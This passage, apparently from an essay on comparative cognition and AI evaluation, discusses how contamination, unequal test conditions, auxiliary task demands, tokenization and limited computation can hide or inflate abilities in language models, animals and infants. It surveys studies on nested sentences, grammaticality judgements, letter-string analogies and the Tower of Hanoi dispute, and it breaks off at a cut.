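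Signs of understanding raise the same problem. A model may write "Oh, I see now" or correct itself halfway through an explanation because people do. Removing the test questions from its training data would not help, since these signs occur throughout human writing. A model that lacks the ability is therefore nearly as likely to show them as one that has it.

The problem is less serious when testers score the answers and ignore the signs that accompany them, because a model can imitate a person's correct answers to new problems only if it has some process that finds those answers.

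### Answers that did not exist at training time

Forecasting gives testers questions whose answers cannot be in any training data. In May, for example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that a central bank will raise interest rates by August. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compares AI bots with professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

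The bots could not have recalled the outcomes, but they might still have used simpler methods than working out how events would unfold. If a central bank raised rates at 2 of its last 20 meetings, a program that always answers "10%" may do fairly well. A bot with access to other people's forecasts could also copy them, much as Hans relied on his questioners' cues.

Testers can check for both by comparing the bots with a program that uses only past frequencies, and by choosing questions on which nobody has published a forecast. They can also change one important fact in the background material and see whether the forecast changes sensibly. Even then, a team's score doesn't show how good each bot is, because combining forecasts can cancel out individual errors.

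New mathematics provides a different kind of test. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn, for example, three numbers into three new ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

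By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Mathematicians can check a counterexample by calculating the Jacobian determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output, since no inverse map could then recover both. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

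The model could not have reproduced a known counterexample, because there wasn't one, and imitating mathematical prose would not have made the determinant constant. So neither contamination nor the gaming problem explains the success. The model may have combined published methods, as mathematicians do, but it still had to find a combination that worked.

The result alone doesn't show how much the model's users contributed or how often the model fails on similar problems. Unrecorded failures weakened the claim about Washoe's "water bird", but unrecorded failures by the model wouldn't undermine this discovery, because chance is a poor explanation for the counterexample. They would still matter in judging whether the model has a reliable ability.

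Testers could measure that by choosing a set of new problems in advance and recording every attempt. They could also ask the model for a different counterexample, or ask which changes to the original would stop it from being a counterexample, and check the answers by calculation.

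## Fair comparison across species and between people and models

Control tests mainly guard against over-attribution. Under-attribution is harder to guard against when the subject is unlike the tester, because a task requirement that is easy for a person may be the hardest part of the test for a dog.

Object permanence is the ability to keep track of an object that is out of sight. In one test for dogs, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container to a place the dog can't see, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. A person would infer where the reward must be. Dogs often fail to find it, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, explain that the container distracted the dogs, who tracked it instead of the reward. They cite an experiment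 by Müller and colleagues (2014) in which a container made dogs do worse even when they could see the reward being moved. Those dogs didn't have to infer a hidden move, so the container itself was an obstacle. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence, though a dog could remember a hidden object without being able to work out a move it never saw.

In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's face and gives it a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to find and touch the mark, researchers take this as evidence that it recognizes itself. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may fail because it isn't motivated to remove the mark. A tester could check this by putting a similar mark on the animal's leg, where the animal can see it without a mirror. If the animal ignores that mark too, its failure with the mirror is weak evidence that it can't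 recognize itself.

Human infants can fail for similar reasons. The psychologist Jean Piaget hid toys under a cloth and found that infants younger than about eight months didn't search for them, even though they could reach for a toy in plain view. He concluded that they didn't yet understand that hidden objects still exist. But searching also requires an infant to plan and carry out two actions, removing the cloth and then grasping the toy. In the 1980s Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that appeared to swing through the space occupied by a hidden box. The infants looked longer at this than at a screen that stopped where the box should have blocked it. This suggests that they remembered the box, although critics have proposed simpler reasons for the longer looks.

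A test is species-fair if its incidental demands are equally hard for each kind of subject. The dog example shows that using the same equipment for every subject doesn't guarantee this.

### Children on laps and apes behind panels

In 2007 the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, listed ways that experiments comparing apes with children treated the two unequally. The children lived with their families and met an experimenter of their own species, usually in the same room and often with a parent beside them. The apes lived in captivity and met an experimenter of another species, often through bars or a transparent panel. Boesch argued that these conditions might explain differences that researchers had attributed to species.

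Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied in 2008 that captivity does not make apes poor subjects and that good experiments include control conditions for each species. If a chimpanzee does well on one problem and badly on a closely matched one with the same panel and experimenter, the panel alone can't explain the failure.

This is a good answer to an obstacle that affects every task equally, but a weaker one when the obstacle matters more for some abilities than for others. A human experimenter may make little difference when an ape has to choose the right tool but a large difference when it has to interpret someone's gesture. Social setting can matter too. According to Buckner, both sides of the theory of mind dispute agree that chimpanzees have had some success responding to what others perceive in competitive settings but have largely failed in cooperative ones.

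### Varying what nobody can equalize

The psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who compared learning in fish, rats and other animals, argued in the 1960s that testers often can't make conditions equal across species. A day without food makes a rat very hungry but may hardly matter to a goldfish, and nobody knows how long a goldfish must fast to be as hungry as the rat. Bitterman proposed varying the condition within each species, a method he called "control by systematic variation". If rats learn a task better than goldfish at every level of hunger tested, hunger is a poor explanation of the difference. If the goldfish do as well as the rats at some level, an earlier test that showed them doing worse was misleading.

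The method covers only the conditions that researchers think to vary. In one of Bitterman's tasks, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switches the correct option. Rats adapt faster after many switches. Early experiments found no such improvement in fish, but later experiments with different training conditions found one.

Euan Macphail drew a general rule from cases like this in his 1982 book *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates*. He argued that researchers should doubt a difference in intelligence between species until they have ruled out explanations based on "contextual variables", such as how well an animal can see the materials or make the required movement, and how much it wants the reward. By that standard, he thought, nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates.

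Critics object that nobody could satisfy Macphail's rule, since a defender of the fish can always suggest another variable. The rule also makes equality the default, much as the strong reading of Morgan's canon makes the lower process the default, and neither default is evidence. Macphail's demand is reasonable when the defender names a testable variable, such as how hungry the goldfish were, but not when the defender says only that something about the test must have been unfair.

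### Firestone's three proposals

Firestone applies this approach to comparisons between people and machines, mainly in image recognition. He first proposes giving machines humanlike limits. People see sharply and in full colour only near the centre of their gaze, while a program may receive a picture that is equally sharp everywhere. A tester could blur the outer parts of the picture before giving it to the program.

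Firestone also proposes giving people machinelike limits. His experiment with Zhou on meaningless patterns did this by having people choose from the networks' fixed list of labels. Someone free to say anything might have answered "that's just noise", which the networks could not do.

Finally, he recommends adapting the task to each kind of subject, which may mean using different materials. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could only just recognize what they showed. Cropping slightly more made people's accuracy fall sharply, but computer vision programs showed no comparable drop. However, Ullman's group had chosen the crops to suit people. When Christina Funke and colleagues instead searched for the smallest crops that a neural network could recognize, its accuracy also fell sharply with a little more cropping.

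An adjustment is fair only if it removes a demand that isn't part of the ability being tested. Reading the questions aloud is fair in a test of arithmetic but not in a test of reading. Even fair adjustments don't always close the gap in performance. Firestone discusses a problem that some kinds of network still fail, and he doesn't think such demands can explain the ways they fail. He compares this with Nim Chimpsky's failure to learn grammar.

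### Nested sentences

A dispute about grammar shows how much unequal preparation can matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "are" goes with "keys" and "holds" goes with "man". The second pair is nested inside the first, so a reader has to remember at the same time that "keys" is plural and "man" is singular.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, compared 61 Italian students with a neural network trained on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots. They used four types of sentence, and the hardest cases had one singular and one plural subject:

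| Type | Example, translated from Italian | Network's errors on the second subject's verb | People's errors on that verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy loves… | Almost none | Few |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows… | Almost none | Few |
| Short nested | The son that the boy observes avoids… | Many, but under 50% | More than for successive sentences |
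| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids… | Over 50% | Just under 50% |

(The last two columns describe cases in which the two subjects differ in number.)

On the long nested sentences, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, the network usually matched the inner verb to the wrong subject. People did only slightly better than guessing (p = 0.028, so guessing would give a result at least this far from 50% about 3% of the time).

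The network and the people did different tasks. The network received the beginning of a sentence, and the researchers counted an error if it gave the wrong form of the verb a higher probability than the right one. People read whole sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Some sentences contained other kinds of mistake, so people couldn't just check the verb's number. But they received instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every one of 540 test sentences.

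The test probably doesn't fully explain the network's failure, because Lakretz and colleagues had some evidence of a cause inside the network. They trained 19 more networks of the same kind and switched off individual units in all 20. Only a few of each network's 1,300 units carried information about whether a noun was singular or plural across a long gap. If those units were occupied by the grammatical number of "son", the network could not reliably hold that of "girl" until its verb arrived.

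Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, asked whether transformers would do better. Their English tests covered four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, a model that receives all the words at once. The GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb of short nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man holds are…". Adding three words raised their error rate above 50% when the nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are…". RoBERTa's error rate also rose above 50% when the nouns were singular, plural and singular.

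People therefore seemed to do better on the hardest sentences. But the human results came from Italian speakers, and most of the models were trained on English. The two Italian transformers failed even on the outer verb of some short nested sentences, which Lakretz and colleagues attributed to too little training.

### How a few examples reversed the result

Andrew Lampinen noticed that people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the beginnings of sentences. He tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, with two example sentences in the prompt. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on more complex nested sentences. The larger version did better than people on almost all the nested structures. With eight examples,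 both versions improved significantly. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models did well even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been given.

Lampinen used larger models as well as better preparation. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, and his models were roughly 5 and 47 times that size, so we can't credit the whole reversal to the examples. But the improvement from two examples to eight happened within the same models, so size can't explain it.

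Neither comparison gives a permanent ranking of people and machines. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Oh and Linzen that current language models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks because the models have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text. This advantage may make nested sentences easier for models than for people, whose memory is limited.

### Did the examples teach the task?

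A critic can object that Lampinen's examples taught Chinchilla the answer instead of revealing an ability it already had. This matters most if the examples allowed a shortcut. In the long nested sentences, a model could get the inner verb right by matching the first verb to the second noun, without analysing the sentence. This shortcut fails when another clause adds a noun before the first verb, as in "The keys that the man that the dogs chase holds are…", where "chase" goes with the third noun, so Chinchilla's success on deeper nesting is evidence against it. A tester could check further by using examples with a different structure from the test sentences.

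Two sentences are also unlikely to teach a model grammar from scratch, and more likely to show it what kind of answer the tester wants. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) notes that people often make errors such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", even though they recognize them as errors. A model trained to predict human text may therefore give "is" a fairly high probability. Correct examples can make it clear that the tester wants grammatical sentences, which a student in a grammar experiment already knows.

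The same objection applies to the students. They had far more practice than two examples, and the feedback could have taught them to look for the second noun. A critic who follows Hume's dictum must worry about both the students and the models. Testers can separate learning from prior ability by reporting scores on the first few items, before feedback has had much effect, and by testing models with zero, two and eight examples. If scores rise suddenly after one or two examples, this suggests that the subject now understands what the tester wants, while a slow rise over hundreds suggests that it is learning the skill.

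*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested 24 volunteers on only one sentence each, to keep them from learning during the test. The sentences were like "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with up to six nested clauses. When the sentences described plausible events, people answered 83% of questions correctly with one nested clause, 67% with two, 39% with three and 72% with four. Each figure comes from only 18 answers, with three people each answering six questions about the same sentence. The jump from 39% to 72% may therefore reflect an easier sentence rather than a change in how people read.

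Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, averaged about 58% on the plausible sentences with four nested clauses when it answered directly, and about 86% with extended thinking, its chain-of-thought mode. The human figure was 72%, so the same model looks worse than people when it answers directly and better when it uses extended thinking.

This is also evidence against a more general objection. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* argues that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models as it does to people. A person who gets lost in a nested sentence may understand it with more time or with pen and paper, but according to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change what a model does. With more computation, though, Claude's accuracy on the hardest questions about plausible sentences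 with six nested clauses rose from 18.0% to 58.8%. It still made many errors, so the extra computation did not remove every limit.

### When one side has read much of the internet

A tester can give people and models the same examples but can't equalize their prior experience with language. Lakretz and colleagues could argue that their LSTM's amount of experience was roughly fair. It was trained on 80 million words, which is more than the fewer than 30 million that children hear in their first three years, but not enormously more, and long nested sentences are rare both in Wikipedia and in ordinary language. For current models, the gap is far too large for that argument, and instructions can't make up for it. The gap matters when comparing how efficiently people and models learn grammar, but it doesn't invalidate a comparison of how well they now handle nested sentences.

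Contamination still affects what a pass means, because a model may have seen the test items in training. New sentences reduce this problem, and implausible ones reduce it further. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", a reader who relies on what waiters and mailmen usually do will get the answer wrong. With six nested clauses and no extended thinking, Claude answered 80.9% of the easiest questions correctly for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. With extended thinking, it scored 94.6% and 91.9%. The gap without extended thinking suggests that Claude was relying partly on familiar associations, and the scores with extended thinking show that it could mostly do without them.

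Bitterman's method is also useful here. Researchers can't give a student and a model equal experience, but they can train models on different amounts of text and test people with different amounts of schooling. If models trained on 100 million words failed a test that models trained on a trillion passed, we would learn how much experience that kind of system needs for the ability, which we couldn't learn by comparing one model with one group of students.

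### What to match and what to report

Testers comparing models with people also need to measure how people perform. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that AI researchers have scrutinized machines' scores but have paid much less attention to how they choose and score the human equivalent. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony and moral judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. In a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, so a model with a perfect score on that test would not be answering as people do.

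*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and algorithms the same items, recruiting enough participants who are new to the task, and asking them how difficult they found it. The checklist below combines this advice with the lessons from animals, infants and nested sentences. When a condition can't be matched, the best substitute is usually to vary it and report every result.

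| Condition | What to match | What to report if matching is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Give both sides the same information about the task, in a form each can use | The exact wording, and scores with no examples, a few and many |
| Practice and feedback | Allow the same number of practice items and corrections | Scores on the first items separately from later ones |
| Test items | Use the same items, or items equally hard for each side | How the items differ and how the tester chose them |
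| Form of answer | Let both sides choose from a list, or let both answer freely | Scores for each form of answer |
| Time and computation | Allow both sides to work step by step, or neither | Scores at several time limits for people and several computation limits for models |
| Senses and movement | Remove demands that only one side can easily meet | Whether each subject can perceive the materials and make the required response |
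| Motivation | Make sure that each subject will attempt an easy version | Scores on the easy version |
| Past experience | Use new items and, where possible, similar amounts of relevant experience | What is known about training or schooling, and how scores change with it |
| Human group | Test enough people on the actual items | Their number, age and background, and the spread of their scores as well as the average |

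## What can hide an ability in a language model

A language model can fail a test because of obstacles outside the ability being tested, even when nobody is comparing it with people. Millière and Rathkopf call these obstacles auxiliary factors. They use the term auxiliary oversight for treating a failure as proof of missing competence without checking for such factors. They complain that AI researchers often ask whether a model passed a test for the wrong reason but seldom ask whether it failed for the wrong reason.

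A factor that makes a test harder is auxiliary only if it is not part of the ability being tested. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) gives the example of an arithmetic test. Larger numbers make the test harder, but handling them is part of arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand, because reading is not part of arithmetic.

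Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models: extra demands made by the task, limits on how much the model can compute before it answers, and interference between mechanisms inside the model. People may overlook a demand that is trivial for them, such as counting to seven, even though counting has been hard for many models.

### Two ways to test one rule of grammar

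*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates two ways of testing whether a model has learned a grammatical rule, using the pair "every child has studied" (correct) and "every child have studied" (incorrect).

One way to test a model's grammar is to number two sentences, ask which is better English, and tell the model to answer "1" or "2". To answer correctly, the model must interpret the question, compare the sentences and connect its choice with the right number. Some models also favour "1" whichever sentence it labels, so the tester asks again with the sentences swapped. A model that always answers "1" then scores 50%.

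The other way is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Both begin with "every child", so that part cancels out:

$$\frac{P(\text{every child has studied})}{P(\text{every child have studied})}=\frac{P(\text{has}\mid\text{every child})}{P(\text{have}\mid\text{every child})}\times\frac{P(\text{studied}\mid\text{every child has})}{P(\text{studied}\mid\text{every child have})}$$

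Suppose that after "every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 4% and "have" 0.1%, and that it gives "studied" 0.2% after "has" and 0.3% after "have". "Every child has studied" is then 40 × 0.67, or about 27, times as probable as "every child have studied", so the model passes. It may still fail when the tester asks which sentence is grammatical, if it can't connect its choice with a number.

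Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave better results. They suggest treating the information in a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works well for grammar but less well for a long calculation, where the model may give the right answer a high probability only after it has written out some steps.

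### Smaller models and bigger obstacles

Young children often fail a test because of its extra demands, while older children can handle them. Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would likewise hurt the performance of smaller language models more than that of larger ones. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding test of each.

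| Ability | More demanding version | Less demanding version | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits by analogy | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word is likely to come next | Measure the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
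| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare their probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

Hu and Frank also tested one model on the digit patterns and the word prediction at ten points during its training. The less demanding versions of the tests revealed both abilities earlier.

Guessing may explain part of the gap in the first two tasks. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting wrong answer is $3. A model that guesses at random will pick $1.50 over $3 about half the time, but it will almost never write "$1.50" by luck. The less demanding version can therefore raise a weak model's score without revealing any hidden ability.

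The grammar comparison doesn't have this problem, because guessing gives 50% in both versions. But its result is only just significant, and the gap hardly changed with size in two of the five model families.

### What do the probabilities show?

The choice between asking and measuring led to a long dispute. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave three OpenAI models 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, and asked ten times whether each was grammatically correct. The models were right 59.0%, 55.6% and 57.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall they answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, and they often changed their answers when asked again. People did no better than the models on the grammatical sentences but much better on the ungrammatical ones, and their answers were more stable. Dentella and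 colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one and compared the probabilities that models gave to the two. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability almost every time on seven of the eight kinds of construction. The exception was nested sentences, on which people scored only 47.1%.

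They also repeated the original question with newer models, adding the two answer options that people had been given. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, while the two older models they retested still scored near chance. So within about a year, some models could pass even the more demanding version. The human scores also depend on disputed labels. 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had classified as ungrammatical.

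Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that people had judged one sentence at a time, while the new method only required the models to compare two. They argue that if probability reveals grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found in the same data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other. They also question the scoring of the prompted answers, since "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" had counted as a correct answer of "C".

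Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* why no probability cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. Suppose people express a common thought once in a million sentences and make a particular grammatical mistake in it one time in a thousand. The faulty sentence then has a probability of one in a billion. A correct sentence that expresses a very strange thought might have a probability of one in a trillion, so any cut-off low enough to accept it would also accept the faulty sentence.

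GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested models on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and found the pattern they expected. On the English pairs, models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. But when grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were drawn at random, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for factors such as length.

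*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of oddity. It changed the endings of sentences, so that John craved a glass of "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops" instead of "cold water". All eight models tested assigned lower probabilities to the nonsensical endings, such as "cold laptops", than to the ungrammatical ones. A low probability therefore doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical.

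A test of a language model's grammar can compare the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one with the same meaning. "Every child has studied" and "every child have studied" express the same thought, so a difference in meaning can't explain why a model gives one of them a higher probability. Familiarity might, because "child has" is a more common sequence than "child have". To rule that out, a tester needs pairs in which the more familiar sequence is ungrammatical. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that relied on neighbouring words would give "is" a higher probability than "are".

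The remaining complaint is that people can judge a single sentence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for this ability in the models' internal activity. They made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using a language model's internal activity after it had processed each sentence.

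Although the classifier was trained on only this crude kind of damage, it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in standard tests better than the model's probabilities did. It was worse than the probabilities at telling plausible from implausible sentences, so it was not just detecting strangeness. It also worked to some extent in other languages. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, it ranked a random grammatical Swedish sentence above a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the probabilities. In Russian, the figures were 65% and 47%.

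This is evidence that the models had information, though far from perfect, about the grammar of single sentences. It counts against the conclusion that Dentella and colleagues drew from wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't show that the models use this information when they write.

### Numbers cut in the wrong places

The way software cuts numbers into tokens is another demand that has nothing to do with arithmetic. Some models receive long numbers in groups of three digits, starting from the left. The sum 7654321 + 5432109 = 13086430 then looks like this:

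| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped from the left | 765 · 432 · 1 | 543 · 210 · 9 | 130 · 864 · 30 |
| Grouped from the right, with commas | 7 · 654 · 321 | 5 · 432 · 109 | 13 · 086 · 430 |

When the groups start from the left, the last group has two digits in the answer but one in each number being added, so the model can't get the answer's last group by adding the groups above it. With commas, the answer's last group is 321 + 109, and the other groups line up too.

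In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse added commas to the numbers they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both models got much better at addition. The more capable model benefited less, which fits Hu and Frank's finding that larger models cope better with extra demands. The commas don't contain any part of the answer, so the improvement is good evidence that the models could already add better than their scores suggested.

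### Too little computation

A person who fails to multiply two long numbers mentally may succeed with pen and paper. A language model has a similar limit because it passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which restricts how many steps in a row it can do before it must answer. Merrill and Sabharwal showed theoretically that models of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but writing out intermediate steps gives them more passes.

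A chain of thought gives a model more time to compute, but it also puts the problem into words, which might help in other ways. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that separates the two. It can send its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so it can compute for longer without writing anything.

Millière and Rathkopf describe one of its test items, in which someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks into jars and has to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights and question, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks" after a few internal steps, but gave "glow sticks", the correct answer, the higher probability after more steps.

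A change on one item with two possible answers could be luck, since extra steps might also turn right answers into wrong ones. The model's overall scores on reasoning tests also rose with the number of steps, which is stronger evidence. The extra steps gave the model no information about jars, so whatever it needed to solve the problem was already in its weights.

This is further evidence that more time can make a difference to a language model. A model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities from the same text each time, but the tester decides how many steps it may take before answering.

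Extra computation can also change how a model solves a problem. With enough attempts, a model might solve a small puzzle by trying every possibility, which would be poor evidence that it understood the puzzle. Testers should therefore include puzzles too large to solve this way.

### Interference inside the model

When a model has learned two ways of producing an answer, one can interfere with the other, much as a bilingual child may fail to name an object in English because the Spanish word comes to mind first. Researchers have found this in small networks trained on modular (clock) arithmetic, where memorized answers kept causing errors after the network had formed a general procedure. Interference may also explain GPT-4o's mistakes when the stated order of the animals' sizes reversed their real order.

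Interference from a memorized answer excuses a model's failure less than a number split badly into tokens does. Under the working definition, understanding has to hold reliably across varied contexts, and a model that keeps falling back on a memorized answer is unreliable. Interference may be evidence that the model has a general procedure, but not that it will use the procedure when it matters.

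### Letter strings and altered alphabets

If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? Most people answer *pqrt*, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 problems like this and three other kinds of analogy. In 2023 they reported that it did better than people on three of the four kinds and nearly as well on the fourth, and concluded that a capacity for analogy had emerged in the model.

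Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that this ability might depend on familiar material. They gave people and several GPT models similar problems with an altered alphabet, printed in the question. For example, swapping *b* and *u* makes part of the alphabet run *r s t b v*. If *cdef* changes to *cdeg*, then *rstb* should change to *rstv*. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will move from *b* to *c* and answer *rstc*. In another version, symbols such as % and & replaced the letters.

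People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also required counting. In the ordinary alphabet, a model has seen many times that *e* comes two places after *c*. In a new alphabet, it has to find a letter's position and count from there, which models of the time did badly. Webb and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-4 could solve the altered problems when allowed to write and run code. People also have to keep their place in the new alphabet, but they can look back at it and point to each letter in turn.

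Letting the model run code might solve too much of the problem for it, though code wouldn't by itself identify the relevant relation. A tester could check counting separately from analogy by asking the model which letter comes two places after *t* in the new alphabet. If the model usually answers correctly but still fails the analogies, difficulty with counting is a poor explanation for the failures. The tester could also print each letter's position next to it and see whether the model solves more of the analogies.

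Even if counting explains the failures with letters, it doesn't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that they also altered the other kinds of problem, including analogies between stories, and in most cases the models' performance again fell more than people's. Comparing stories doesn't require counting letters. The evidence therefore suggests that those models had a limited ability, which their scores on altered alphabets probably understated.

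### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A similar dispute began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

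The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed as the number grew, and they almost always failed with 10. They also wrote shorter chains of thought near the point of collapse, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

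Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, written with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus. He later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but readers can check its main objections independently.

One explanation for the failures was that the models ran out of room. They could write up to about 64,000 tokens and had to list every move. If a move takes about 10 tokens, 15 discs require some 330,000 tokens, so no model could have given a complete answer. But 10 discs require only about 10,000, which leaves plenty of room for working, so the limit does little to explain failures at that size.

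The scoring is a better excuse for failing with 10 discs, because one wrong move ruined the whole answer. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake. At 99% per move, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle. A tester could instead show the model a position from the middle of the solution and ask only for the next move.

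Lawsen also reported that models could solve the 15-disc puzzle in fewer than 5,000 tokens when asked for a short program that prints the moves. This avoids the limit on length, but the models may have recalled the program from training, because it is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. A program for a version with an unusual rule, such as a ban on moving discs directly between two of the pegs, would be better evidence of ability.

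The other objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the models were still marked as failing when they didn't solve it. Those items should be thrown out because they can't measure anyone's ability.

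However, one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 crossings, though it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves. Neither the length of the answer nor an impossible puzzle can explain that difference. The Tower of Hanoi may have been more common in its training data, as Shojaee and colleagues suggested.

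Both disputes are about models from 2025 or earlier, so neither result should be taken as a limit on current ones. Today's models commonly write and run code, which they can use to count letters and list thousands of moves. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to work out for themselves, are also evidence against a general inability to solve unfamiliar puzzles in many steps. These results don't show whether the older models failed because they lacked the ability or because of the obstacles.

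### When an excuse is good enough

Someone determined to defend a model's abilities can find an excuse for any failure. Dentella and colleagues warn that if defenders can dismiss every test that works for people as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have humanlike language can never be proved wrong. They add that this shifts the burden of proof from those who make the claim to those who doubt it.

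The worry is justified, and Macphail's rule about animals raised it too. Researchers can address it by testing whether the proposed obstacle affects performance, as Müller and colleagues did with the container that distracted dogs. Hu and Frank's prediction about smaller models could also have proved false, and they found no significant support for it in one of their four tasks.

An excuse should meet four conditions:

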